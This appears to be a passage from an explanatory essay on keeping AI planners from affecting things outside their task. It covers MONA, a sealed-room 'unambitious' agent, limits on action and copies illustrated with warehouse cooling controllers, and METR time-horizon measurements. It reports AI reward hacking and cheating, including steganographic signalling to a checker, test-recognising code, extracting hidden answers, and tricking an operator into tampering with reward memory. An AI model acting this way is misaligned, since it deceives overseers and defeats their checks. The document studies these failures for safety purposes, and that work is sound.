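The protection is lost if the approval depends on what actually happens. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of letting a fixed copy of a model finish the job. The model in training learned to pass nationality to the fixed copy through the tone of its summary, so the hack came back. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step, such as code that recognizes the expected tests and returns stored answers. It still leaves an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action. An overseer who thinks only about room A will approve heating it even when the heat leaks into room B.

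Almost by definition, a MONA agent also earns less measured reward than an ordinarily trained one. It would probably not learn anything like AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a blunder to top players during the match against Lee Sedol but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for systems whose strategies people can no longer judge. They don't recommend it for current systems, and suggest better monitoring first.

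### A planner in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) added a physical barrier to the same idea in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. Their imagined agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent chooses its actions to maximize its reward for the current episode only. If the operator presses the button to leave, the episode ends, any remaining steps get a reward of zero, and the door opens only after that. The agent's rewards for the episode are therefore fixed before it can affect anything outside, so gaining power there would not increase them.

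The link through the door isn't weak, since the operator may walk out with the design for a new drug or with terrible advice, but it opens too late to matter to the agent.

Cohen and colleagues point out a gap in this reasoning. The agent has to learn how its world works, and it might come to believe that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory finally holds. It could then expect to gain by tricking the operator into having somebody alter that number after the episode. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this belief fits the agent's experience as well as the true one. To make the agent favor the true one, Cohen and colleagues multiply the initial probability of each model of the world by β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1 and ℓ is the number of memory cells the model needs to predict events during an episode. They expect a model that also tracks events outside the room to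 need extra cells. If β is one half, ten extra cells reduce a model's initial probability about a thousandfold.

They then prove that as β approaches zero, the probability approaches one that, from some episode onwards, the agent always plans with a model in which its own effects outside the room don't influence its rewards. The proof and the set-up rest on several assumptions:

- The agent's list of possible models includes the true one, and its list of possible policies for the human who teaches it includes the real one.
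- Any sufficiently accurate model of the dangerous kind needs more memory than the true model.
- No information leaves the room while the door is closed.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

An agent that satisfied the assumption about the true model would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives, so nobody could run it. As evidence for the assumption about memory, Cohen and colleagues report that memory use rose with the size of the environment among the better systems on a public leaderboard of learning tasks. This falls far short of showing that the assumption holds for every accurate model of a room and its surroundings.

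The theorem also doesn't give a time by which the agent becomes safe. A later version of the paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), offers only informal claims about the agent's behaviour before then. The intuition is that the agent learns that it gets no more reward once the door opens well before it can plan competently for the outside world.

Being unambitious in this sense is also different from being confined. The agent gains from answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues do not consider this fault dangerous, and they think operators can discover and correct it by trial and error. But what happens outside depends on how people use the answers there, and the theorem does not limit that.

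### Limits on action, effort and time

Limiting what a planner can do limits its side effects as well as its deliberate plans. A heater may lack the control energy to push room B past the tolerance, and a controller penalized for computation may stop computing before a weak link becomes worth studying. If the environment outside the task domain recovers quickly, or the planner's influence fades before reaching it, a modest limit may keep the planner inside its domain indefinitely.

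The planner must not be able to lift the limit itself. A fuse that cuts the heater off at 100 watts still works if the software changes. A "maximum 100 watts" setting is weaker protection if the controller can edit it.

Limiting the length of each run may not limit the total effect when a planner runs repeatedly. Suppose a controller runs for a few hours each night and each run warms room B by 0.3 degrees, within the half-degree tolerance. If a tenth of the warming remains by the next night, the total never exceeds about 0.33 degrees. If nine tenths remains, the total passes half a degree on the second night and approaches three degrees over the following weeks. Resetting the controller every morning does not prevent this buildup unless the room is also returned to its original temperature.

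### A claim that somebody can check

People can combine these limits into a claim about a particular planner. Suppose a company sells software controllers for large refrigerated warehouses. Each adjusts the temperature to protect the stock and save electricity. The outside here is the electricity grid, whose operator can accept a sudden change in demand of up to 500 megawatts (MW).

| What the claim has to state | Entry for the cooling controller |
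|---|---|
| Links considered | The warehouse's power supply |
| Coupling ε | 0.2 MW of demand per degree of change in the temperature setting |
| Range of action | 5 degrees either side of the usual setting |
| Duration | Any single hour |
| Number of copies | 1 |
| Amplification | None for changes below 400 MW |
| Incentive | A lower electricity bill, with no reward for affecting the grid |
| Tolerance | 500 MW |

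Multiplying ε by the range of action gives 1 MW, which is 1/500 of the tolerance. A single controller can't harm the grid even if it tries to, so the claim doesn't depend on the entry about incentive.

Suppose the company sells 1,000 of them. If each one raises or cuts its demand by 1 MW every hour, at random and independently of the others, most of the changes cancel out. The standard deviation of the net change is √1,000, or about 32 MW, and the chance of exceeding 500 MW in a given hour is less than one in 10^50. If all 1,000 change demand in the same direction at once, the net change is 1,000 MW, twice the tolerance. Each controller's coupling and range are the same in both cases.

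Between these extremes, if N controllers have an average correlation of ρ with each other, then

typical total = √(N × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)) MW

With 1,000 controllers and a correlation of 0.01, this is about 105 MW, which still seems comfortable. But the correlation could be 0.01 because the controllers are independent in 99 hours out of 100 and move together in the remaining one. The total would then reach 1,000 MW in about 88 hours of the year. An inspector who measured only the average correlation would miss these hours.

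The controllers can act at the same time without communicating or gaining anything from disturbing the grid, because they run the same software and read the same electricity prices. When the price drops, each cools its warehouse to save money, so they all do it in the same minute. The entry about incentive is accurate for each controller, but it doesn't cover whether their ordinary work coincides.

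The company can avoid relying on independence by limiting the number of copies. Even if they all act at once, 500 controllers stay within 500 MW. The entry for amplification reduces that number. Suppose a sudden drop of 400 MW causes other equipment using 300 MW to disconnect automatically, so that demand falls by 700 MW. The company can then give its guarantee only for fewer than 400 controllers. If it wants to sell 1,000, it could restrict each one to 0.3 MW, or make them respond to prices at different times and test that they do.

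### How the claim can stop being true

The table lists only one link, but there may be others. The controllers' demand affects the price of electricity, which other companies' controllers also read, so a change in one group can set off a change in another. The company can also update all its controllers at once over the internet, so a faulty update could switch off every warehouse on the same afternoon, whatever the controllers had learned about prices.

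The figure for ε may also be right only for ordinary use. Engineers who change the temperature setting by a degree and read the electricity meter after an hour will find 0.2 MW per degree. But a warehouse has several compressors, and restarting them all together might draw an extra 3 MW for a few seconds, which hourly readings would hardly show. If controllers could time their restarts to coincide, 167 of them would be enough to exceed the tolerance. To measure this surge, the company would have to ask somebody with the same access as the controller to cause the largest possible swing in demand, instead of watching what the controller normally does. That person might still miss the way to cause the largest swing.

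Leverage can also grow after the measurement. The owners may install bigger compressors, or the company may sell more copies or replace the software with a more capable version that finds the compressor trick by itself.

AI systems have improved quickly enough for this to matter. METR, a non-profit that evaluates them, measures a system's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete about half the time. Task length here means how long the task takes a human expert. This is different from a planner's horizon, the period over which the planner counts consequences. But a system that can complete longer tasks can also carry out longer plans through a link, if it has a reason to.

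Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the time horizon on software tasks rose from about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In January, her median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours. By early March, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

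These figures are very uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true increase could be almost nothing or more than tenfold. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. For GPT-5.6 Sol, The Decoder reports estimates from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how one counts the model's cheating, and METR considers none of them reliable. In one case of cheating that METR (2026) describes, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

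It is also unclear what a longer time horizon means for other work. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that the tasks are well defined and self-contained, while real work often involves other people and changing goals. Fithian (2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that systems manage much shorter tasks there than METR's trend implies, and that the gap is growing.

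METR updated its measurements in November 2026, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

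Earlier versions of METR's chart showed the time horizon doubling about every four months. If a planner's leverage through some link grew at the same rate, a tenfold safety margin would last about 13 months. Nobody has shown that leverage grows this way, and for many links it can't. A cooling controller limited by a 1 MW fuse can shift demand by at most 1 MW, however capable its software becomes. But if the company's claim depends on the controller not knowing how to time the compressors, the company has to retest that claim with every new version.
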